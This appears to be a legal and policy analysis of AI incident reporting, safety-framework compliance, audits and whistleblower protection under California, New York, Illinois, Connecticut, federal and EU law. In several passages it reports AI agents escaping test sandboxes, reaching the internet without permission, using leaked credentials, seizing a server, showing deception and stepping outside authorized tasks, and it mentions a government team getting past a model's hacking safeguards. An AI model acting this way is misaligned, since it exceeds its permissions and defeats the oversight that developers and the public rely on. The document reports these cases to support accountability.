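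Suppose a company runs a test five times to see whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and one run crosses the level at which the company has promised extra safeguards. A manager calls that run an outlier and leaves it out of the summary for California officials. The omission is reportable, even though the model did nothing wrong, because the officials will rely on an incomplete result. Even if the run is an outlier, the summary could include it and explain why the company discounts it.

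A test run left out of a filing is the hardest of these to discover. There is no victim to report it and no monitor will flag it, so the state will probably learn about it only if a member of the testing team reports it. Legal protection should therefore cover an employee who reasonably believes that a filing omits an important result, even if the manager turns out to have had a good scientific reason for omitting it.

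The line leaves room for argument about whether an error is large enough to change a conclusion, and companies will tend to decide that it is not. That would be harder if they had to write down, before each test, what score would lead them to delay a release or add safeguards.

### What outside audits add

SB 53 does not require anyone to compare a company's claims with its records, as an outside auditor could. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

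Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must have access to all necessary materials and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. If the framework promised extra safeguards above a certain test score, an auditor who read the logs could find the missing run.

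The audit has some obvious weaknesses. It measures a company against its own framework, which may be vague about testing. A yearly audit can come long after a release, when several newer models have replaced the one in question. The company may also remove trade secrets and security details before sending the report to the state, and the law gives officials no explicit right to see the full version. But the company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators might be able to obtain it later.

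California has so far concentrated on the auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive). A California Assembly analysis of SB 813 describes a new commission that would write minimum and more demanding standards, along with procedures for suspending or removing auditors.

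These laws could make audits more trustworthy, since an auditor that might lose its registration has a reason to resist pressure from a client. They do not appear to require developers to hire an auditor. In July, DLA Piper described Illinois's audit requirement as the only one in American AI law, and it probably still is.

Independent investigators may learn more under a good contract than under either state's law. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation were much narrower. Apollo Research is trying a more permanent arrangement, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. It has announced a first pilot with OpenAI (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded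 evaluations for AI monitoring*). The METR and Apollo arrangements exist only because the companies agreed to them.

Even an auditor with full access works mainly from records. If managers cancel a test because they expect a bad result, or tell a researcher not to try a stronger version of it, the logs may contain nothing unusual. The researcher will know why the test wasn't run, and an auditor can find out by interviewing staff without their managers present.

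## Undisclosed capabilities and misleading safety statements

A company can also run a sound test, get an alarming result and tell nobody outside. This leaves an undisclosed capability, which is a dangerous ability that the developer knows about or suspects but has not reported to the authorities or the public. There is no incident to report, because no log is false and no control has failed. Other duties may still require the company to disclose something, but most apply only once it releases the model or makes a claim about it.

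### How an ability stays unknown

California requires a public report on a frontier model only when the developer deploys it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or test it does not count. A company could therefore let all its engineers use a model for a year, and invite outside testers to examine it, without publishing a report. This may be dangerous, because companies sometimes run unreleased models with safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

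Even for a model that a company plans to release, the report can come as late as launch day. If testers find in January that a model can break into hospital networks, and the company launches it in July, hospitals may have no warning at all. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case in which users got the model before the report. Google's users appear to have had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while the company cited the previous model's evaluation.

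A published finding can also be too vague to be useful. SB 53 only requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and it does not specify how detailed those summaries must be. For example, "improved performance on biology tasks" could describe a small gain or a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

Loose wording can also exaggerate a model's capabilities. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says only that the company could not rule out that level of capability, though it had no definitive evidence of it.

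### Duties that apply without an incident

SB 53 covers internal models mainly by requiring periodic summaries. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have made developers publish these risk assessments.

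On a quarterly schedule, a new finding would wait about six weeks on average, and up to three months, to appear in these summaries. The duty covers only existing assessments, so a company that has not examined a risk has nothing to summarize. But its published framework must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and skipping an assessment promised there is a separate violation of the law.

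SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The California Assembly lists this exemption among the bill's later amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

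The ban does not cover silence, such as a company saying nothing about a model's ability to help with biological weapons. But a company probably has misled people if it announces that none of its models can give such help after checking only the ones on sale. Many cases would depend on what staff had written down before the announcement. The outcome is less clear when a press officer doesn't know what the testers know, because the statute does not specify whose good faith counts.

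The third duty, to follow the published framework, can be the strictest, because a company may promise more than the law requires. The company may also change the framework, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. How easily anyone can prove a breach depends on the framework's wording. Model Republic recounts that xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but because the limit was a number, anyone could compare the model's score with it.

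In Europe, developers have to notify the authorities much earlier, but the notice gives them little information about a model's dangers. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the test for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will. The usual test is the amount of computing used in training, so the notice can be due before training ends and before anyone has tested what the model can do. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put it on the European market, but a model that stays inside the company may never need one.

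### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous abilities, has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High rating for cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misuse by customers. On one reading, it also triggers safeguards to stop the model from deceiving staff, sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without this second set of safeguards. The group argued that the release broke the law because SB 53 had made the framework's promises binding, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

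OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. OpenAI had already made this argument in the system card, where it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal use of such a model required the safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release.

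If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI comes close to admitting in the system card that they were not in place. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledges that this could not prevent harm as an adequate safeguard for internal use would have to. It also reports that the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. That is some reassurance about the model, but it does not settle whether OpenAI kept its promise.

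The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and no fixed threshold, so it relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The card describes the model's performance in simulated network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and reports that an American government testing centre saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work. This does not prove that the model had crossed a threshold, since OpenAI had not set one. But OpenAI rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

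The good-faith exemption would not help OpenAI, because it covers statements, not failures to follow a framework. A court would have to decide whether a company may resolve an ambiguity in its own policy in its favour on the day of a release. It might also have to decide whether the note in the system card explained the framework or changed it. If the note materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

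No official finding on the allegation has become public. In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project made a second, more easily checked allegation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the law's requirements. It sets out risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier in any category.

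OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the events of July had made most obvious. A company with two frameworks can measure itself against whichever suits it. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, a definition that is probably broad enough to cover both.

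### Lawsuits and the FTC inquiry

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of telling the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refuses to give details about all the incidents it knows of.

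The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. These older laws do not require a catastrophic risk, which may explain the choice. The accusations are unproven, but if they are proven, they would suggest that ordinary law on misleading the public covers more of an AI company's testing than SB 53, which was written for that purpose.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a similar power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Its long-standing policy treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertised an agent as safe with private files, but left out that the agent had leaked such files in tests, could therefore face FTC action even if everything it said was true. The power is less well suited to models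 used only inside a company, because they have no customers to mislead, unless the company's general claims about safety helped to sell its other products.

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency sent the demands on 14 October and that each runs to more than 50 pages. The demands cover marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators need the marketing materials because a deception case has to compare what a company claimed with what it knew. The FTC has not announced a finding against either company.

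Curi also reports that a federal task force on superintelligence, which the FTC's chair helps lead, announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately. As described, the mandate covers only incidents, so a company could still keep quiet about a dangerous ability that nobody had used.

### Models held back

Companies sometimes reveal more than they have to. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had made a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. SB 53 counts such sharing as deployment if the model is above the compute threshold, so Anthropic may have had to publish a report, but it could have described the ability far more vaguely. Its announcement gave outsiders claims to check, and the research group Epoch AI concluded in June that the jump in exploiting software flaws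 was real and about seven months ahead of trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws.

The public learned from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Reuters on 28 September, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after internal safety tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, and OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards. OpenAI was cautious in not releasing it, but because it did not deploy the model, SB 53 did not require a public report, however bad the results were. If staff had kept using the model, OpenAI would have had to give the state only a confidential summary.

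OpenAI had been more open in August about an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it disclosed that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, its highest level for hacking, and paused work on it (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*). Two weeks earlier, several safety experts had argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack already met that definition, but OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September with a Critical rating. The public learned of the danger before the release only because OpenAI chose to announce it.

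### When silence becomes reportable

In the following hypothetical case, a company's legal position changes little as evidence of a dangerous capability grows. A large frontier developer uses an unreleased model only for its own research. On 3 May, a tester notices that the model has found an error in a pathogen experiment that most specialists would miss. On 20 May, biologists confirm that the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. On 1 June, further tests place it above the level at which the company's framework requires extra safeguards. On 10 June, an executive who has read the results tells reporters that none of the company's models could help anyone make such a weapon.

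| Date | What the company knows | California law today | A better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | It suspects the ability | No report | Keep a record and test further |
| 20 May | It has confirmed the ability | Include any risk assessment in the next summary | The same, with the test results |
| 1 June | The ability is above its own danger level | Apply the promised safeguards; include any assessment in the next summary | Confidential notice to the state within 72 hours |
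| 10 June | Its public denial is false | A violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million | The same, plus a prompt correction |

Nothing in this sequence is a critical safety incident.

A suspicion that a model has a dangerous ability is too weak a basis for a report. Testers have many suspicions, most come to nothing, and a duty to report each one would discourage people from writing them down. But a company should not be able to delay a report for months by never running the decisive test. OpenAI sets warning scores for hacking in advance, and once a model passes all of them, the company treats the model as dangerous unless it can show otherwise. The law could likewise treat an ability as confirmed once the company can no longer rule it out.

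The company's own danger level is the best trigger for a prompt notice, because the company chose it before seeing the result and can hardly call reaching it trivial afterwards. But companies can set the level too high or describe it too loosely. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that the Critical definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room to argue about whether even the Hugging Face attack qualified. It would help to also require notice whenever a company delays or shelves a model because of a safety result. Such decisions are easy to identify, and this second trigger would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra.

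A false denial is the clearest case, and the law already forbids it. It is hard to detect, though, because everyone who can compare the denial with the test results works for the company. Kodama and Chen count false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk among the violations that any California employee may report. An employee who knew only that the company was keeping quiet could not cite that violation.

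### Attackers and competitors

Companies object that early disclosure would help thieves and competitors. After a public notice that an unreleased model can help design pathogens, thieves would know whose weights are worth stealing. Competitors would know that the ability is within reach, which may help them more than any technical detail and could push them to hurry. These are good reasons not to publish every finding immediately.

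They are much weaker reasons to keep it from the government. A confidential notice only needs to name the model, the kind of danger, the level it reached and the safeguards in place. The prompts, test questions and training methods can stay with the company. Even a public document can report a finding without explaining how to reproduce it. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card discloses that British government testers needed about ten hours to develop a single message that, given repeated attempts, could get round the model's safeguards on most of a set of forbidden hacking requests. The card does not include the message, and OpenAI kept other details that might help attackers in an internal report.

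SB 53 allows the same separation in public reports. Companies may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Confidential notices carry some risk too. An office that held notices from every developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and officials can leak them. Short notices would limit the damage, but a list of which companies have which dangerous models would still be sensitive, so California would need to protect it better than most of its records.

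Secrecy also hurts defenders. If Mythos Preview really was about seven months ahead of trend, the organizations that got it early had perhaps that long to fix their software before other models caught up. They would have lost that time if Anthropic had kept the capability secret. Biological dangers are different because defenses against a pathogen can't be developed quickly and the public can do little with a warning. Health and security agencies can do more, so early notice of these dangers should go to the government, and the public can be told later.

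## Which employee disclosures the law protects now

An employee who warns officials about an escaped agent or a hidden capability is protected only if a law covers both the employee and the subject of the warning. State incident-reporting laws apply to developers wherever they are based, but whistleblower protection usually depends on where the employee works. California's rules matter most because most of the major American developers are there.

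### California's two statutes

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, the main whistleblower provision in SB 53, protects only "covered employees", the staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody knows yet how many people that includes, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the term could cover a large share of a company's staff. Anyone who works on information security, for instance, is arguably responsible for preventing thefts of model weights. The term could also cover only the safety team, or only the members of that team who work on catastrophic risks.

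Receiving a notice of rights is one sign that someone is covered, because every frontier developer must give the notice to its covered employees, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. A recipient can argue that the company considered them covered.

SB 53 protects these employees when they report violations of the act or specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk. The danger must be to health or safety, even though a catastrophic risk can consist entirely of property damage, so a researcher who foresees a billion-dollar loss but no injuries may have no protection. The harm must also come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events and still not qualify. A cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a person directed the model to carry it out.

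Section 1102.5, also on FindLaw, covers fewer subjects than section 1107.1 but many more people. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, or to a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It also protects people who refuse to take part in something illegal, people the employer suspects of reporting, and relatives of a whistleblower. Section 1107.1 doesn't protect relatives, which the institute thinks could deter people in the San Francisco area, where both partners often work in AI.

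An employee who reports that their company missed SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident necessarily reveals the incident too, and the institute believes the law protects both disclosures. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, so an engineer at a smaller developer has fewer violations to report. Some employees may not know whether SB 53 applies to their employer, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, the institute could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

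Section 1102.5 also leaves employers free to act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. Section 1107.1 contains no such exception.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York protects more people than California does, and for a wider range of warnings. Section 740 of its Labor Law, in FindLaw's text, covers current and former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that something their employer does breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The law protects these workers for telling, or threatening to tell, a supervisor or a public body, which includes members of Congress, courts, agencies and the police.

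The main drawback is that anyone going to a public body must usually first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would have evidence destroyed or already knows and will not act.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds no whistleblower protection and only preserves rights under existing law. The original bill had a whistleblower clause that covered employees and contractors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed the clause, and that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that state labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

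Bores is largely right about what people may report, and from 1 January 2027 section 740 will also cover reports that a company has broken the RAISE Act. But unlike California's law, section 740 doesn't forbid contracts that prevent disclosure. It also doesn't require companies to set up an anonymous internal channel.

Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, part of which is reprinted in SB 315, sets an even lower bar. Since January 2025, it has required only that the employee believe in good faith that the employer's activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

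SB 315's whistleblower section, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is weaker. It protects only covered employees and uses California's catastrophic-risk test. The act creates no right for workers to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty. An Illinois risk analyst would therefore usually do better under the general act. SB 315 also amends that act to forbid retaliation for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI law, without specifying who must receive the disclosure. A worker could argue that this covers a disclosure to anyone, though a court might not agree.

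Connecticut has had a law on whistleblowers at frontier developers since 1 October 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) applies to any frontier developer doing business in the state and does not expressly require the employee to work there. The act bans rules, policies and contracts that allow a company to punish whistleblowers, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it the same way. A company that fires a whistleblower without such a policy could therefore argue that it has not broken this section, although Connecticut's general whistleblower statute might still apply.

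The Connecticut definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out models that evade their developer's control. To be protected, an employee worried about an escaped agent would have to fear that it would involve a weapon, a serious crime or a cyberattack. A cyberattack must damage data or disrupt a system, so an agent that only read stolen files would not meet that definition. Only the attorney general can enforce the section, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

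### Federal securities law

Two federal statutes protect people who report that a company has misled its investors, so they cover reports of an AI safety failure only when the failure makes something the company told investors false or misleading. For example, if a developer says in its prospectus that it tests dangerous models in isolated systems, but staff know that agents have repeatedly escaped those systems, an employee who reports this is reporting possible securities fraud. The employee doesn't have to estimate how many deaths the agents might cause.

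The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can apply to both private and listed companies because both sell securities. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) contrasts Dodd-Frank, which has no monetary threshold, with SB 53. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects people who tell a supervisor, another federal agency or a member of Congress, but it applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities.

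Anthropic's staff therefore gained the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley when the company went public in November 2026. American employees of Google and Meta already had it. Staff in states with weaker laws gained much more than those in California, where section 1102.5 already protected employees who told a manager about a breach of federal law. Californian staff are now also protected if they go to Congress, which may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. They can take a retaliation claim to court even if their contract requires private arbitration, a requirement that Luskin notes SB 53 permits. Employees have more to report once their company is listed, because it must regularly tell investors about its risks.

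### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the starting date for employees with contracts under EU law. The postponement of the rules on high-risk systems does not appear to have changed that date.

The directive protects far more people than California does, including contractors, volunteers, board members, job applicants, former workers, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach that has happened or very likely will. A danger that breaches no rule is not enough, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who sees a company ignore a serious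 danger can often argue that it has broken the law.

The Code of Practice goes further by committing its signatories not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe, even if the company has not breached anything. But signatories make this commitment to regulators, so a worker may not be able to enforce it in court.

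The AI Office accepts anonymous whistleblower reports through an online tool. An employee in San Francisco can use it, but section 1102.5 protects only reports about violations of American law. If OpenAI punished a California employee for reporting only a breach of the AI Act, that employee might have no protection except the promise in the Code.

In the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects employees and some contractors and agency staff if they reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety, among other things. The danger need not be illegal, and a danger to one person is enough. Disclosures to regulators or the public must meet more conditions than disclosures to the employer.

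### Burdens of proof and remedies

California's rules on proof favour employees. Justice Kruger explained how they apply to section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, and SB 53 uses the same rules. Suppose a company fires a researcher who had two poor performance reviews and also wrote to the attorney general. If the researcher shows that the letter contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them for the reviews alone.

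If the company succeeds, the researcher gets nothing. Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law* describes a recent appeals court decision that denied even legal fees in that situation.

| Law | What the worker must show | What the employer can answer | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 | The report was a contributing factor | It would have done the same anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | Court orders and legal fees; damages unclear |
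| California, section 1102.5 | The same | The same | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, legal fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York, section 740 | The employer acted because of the report | It acted on other grounds | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for willful violations |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The report was a contributing factor | It would have done the same anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | Reinstatement, lost pay with interest, and special damages |
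| Dodd-Frank | The employer acted because of the report | It acted on other grounds | Reinstatement and double lost pay |
| EU directive | They made a report and then suffered harm | It had justified reasons unrelated to the report | Set by each country |

The researcher in this example might win in California and lose in New York, where the company does not have to meet the higher standard of proof. New York courts can also order an employee to pay the company's legal costs if the claim had no basis.

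Under section 1107.1, a court can issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has violated it. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A researcher whose shares vest in three months could gain more from staying employed until then than from damages several years later.

An employee has three years to sue under section 1102.5, or one year to complain to California's Labor Commissioner. New York allows two years, and Sarbanes-Oxley allows only 180 days. Work Lawyers describes a California rule that presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report, but section 1102.5 contains no such presumption, so a court might not apply it.

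The fixed penalties are too small to deter a frontier developer. The $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5 is 0.002% of $500 million, the revenue a company must exceed to count as large under SB 53. An award for lost pay could be much bigger, especially if it included equity.

### Reporting the May warning signs at OpenAI

Around 26 May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents in a hacking test were using a message board and had reached the internet without permission. Suppose that on 29 May someone describes this in a letter to California's attorney general, adds that the tests are continuing, and loses their job or contract as a result. A court would have to judge the writer's belief by what they knew in May, before the attack in July.

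A risk researcher would have a fairly good case under section 1107.1. The agents had evaded their developer's control, one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. It would be harder for the researcher to show why it was reasonable to think that these agents, with some safeguards switched off, could cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires. It would help if the letter mentioned hospital networks, because a warning only about stolen data might not describe a danger to health or safety. OpenAI could reply that models had escaped from sandboxes before without causing a disaster. The researcher would probably win, but this is far from certain.

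An engineer outside the risk team who wrote the same letter would probably have no protection. They might have some if their job included security and the court read "covered employee" broadly. They would also have some if they reasonably believed that OpenAI had broken a promise in its published framework, such as one to contain or monitor these tests.

The logs contained better evidence for the engineer, showing that on 26 May some agents used leaked credentials to create files on Hugging Face. Someone who saw this could reasonably have suspected a breach of computer-crime law, and section 1102.5 would have protected them for reporting it even if prosecutors later disagreed. But OpenAI seems to have learned about the credentials only when it investigated the July attack.

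Independent contractors would have no claim under either California statute unless a court decided they were really employees. The institute thinks people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are. Staffing agency workers may be better protected, because section 1102.5 also applies to some companies that use agency labour, though only for reports of violations.

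An evaluator who works for an outside testing organization would have no protection against OpenAI, which could end their access. But their own employer could not lawfully punish them for reporting a suspected violation, because section 1102.5 also covers reports about violations by other companies.

It is unclear whether California law protects a former employee who writes the letter after leaving. Neither California statute expressly covers reports made after leaving, or lawsuits by the former employer. Section 1102.5 does forbid a new employer to punish someone for a report they made in an earlier job. New York's law covers former employees and protects them against threats to their future employment.

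| Who writes the letter | California, if it reports only a danger | California, if it reports a suspected violation | The same job in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk researcher | Probably protected | Protected | Probably protected |
| Engineer outside the risk team | Probably not protected | Protected | Probably protected |
| Independent contractor | Not protected | Not protected | Probably protected |
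| Employee of an outside evaluator | Not protected | Protected only against their own employer | Probably not protected |
| Former employee | Probably not protected | Unclear | Probably protected |

The New York column assumes that the writer has told a supervisor first or has a valid reason not to. The evaluator is poorly protected there because section 740 covers only the activities of the worker's own employer. Federal securities law would add little protection for any of the five, since OpenAI was a private company in May and the letter went to a state official. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act did not yet apply.

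The same letter would have been easier to defend in California six weeks later. By then, agents had taken administrator control of an internal server and disabled it, and OpenAI had restarted the tests.

### Criticism of California's clause

Critics argue that SB 53 protects too few people and sets too high a threshold for danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. According to Luskin, the law leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors, and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents.

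The law's defenders can reasonably argue for limiting these protections to employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents. The institute, despite its own criticisms, accepts that these employees are probably best placed to assess the risks, so their reports should be better informed. Any employee can still report a violation, including the many new kinds SB 53 created. The limit also reduces how many people can take confidential details about a model out of the company with legal protection.

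The May case shows a weakness in this reply. The team that saw the warning signs may have been ordinary engineers. An engineer could pass the concern to a risk researcher, who could then report it with protection. But if no law had been broken, neither statute would clearly protect the engineer for passing it on.

The objection to the danger test is stronger. The institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and calls the threshold unprecedented. Luskin expects companies to dispute every phrase of the definition, which would make lawsuits long and expensive. Luskin also criticizes the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the Nevada atomic tests, which were lawful but still killed people.

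Whistleblowers need only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is foreseeable and material, a standard that the institute considers friendly to them. Luskin overstates the requirement in suggesting that they would have to show that it is. Still, it is hard to form a reasonable belief about how many people a risk could kill. An engineer who watches an agent escape can tell that it is dangerous, but can only guess whether it could kill 40 people or 60. A high threshold keeps ordinary disagreements out of court, but the words "specific and substantial" should already exclude most of them.

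Luskin also complains that section 1107.1 does not expressly provide for lost pay or damages. The institute believes that the Labor Code's usual remedies apply, and the section preserves remedies under other state laws. One of these is a claim for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, which Luskin thinks gives AI employees in California significant rights without the statute's burdens. If courts read both the Labor Code remedies and the public policy claim more narrowly, a researcher who reported a danger that broke no law could win under section 1107.1 but recover only legal fees and a court order.

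## Bills before the US Congress

An AI worker's legal protection now depends largely on which state they work in. Several proposals in Congress would change that, or would require companies to report incidents to the federal government. None appears to have become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although their sponsors can reintroduce them.

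The strongest bill for employees would not require companies to report anything, while the leading bill on incident reporting does not mention whistleblowers.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S.1792 in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers or the public do (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460. In May 2026 the tracking site BillTrack50 listed seven sponsors for S.1792, but no action since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced.

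The Senate text of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect workers who report any violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

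The danger test sets no minimum number of deaths. Courts that apply similar words to federal employees consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a model that, after a little manipulation, plans cyberattacks capable of crippling critical infrastructure. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misdescribes its test results. A worker who reported this would probably meet the test. Bullock and Arnold doubt that the test would cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

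The clause on security lapses is easier to satisfy, because a worker can report a lapse even if nothing was stolen, and without showing a danger to the public. If an unknown account had read part of a model's weights, an employee could report that without knowing whether anyone had obtained a usable copy.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem. A worker who reasonably believed they were reporting one of the listed problems would be protected even if they were wrong. The bill would protect only "lawful" acts and would not cover disclosures to the press.

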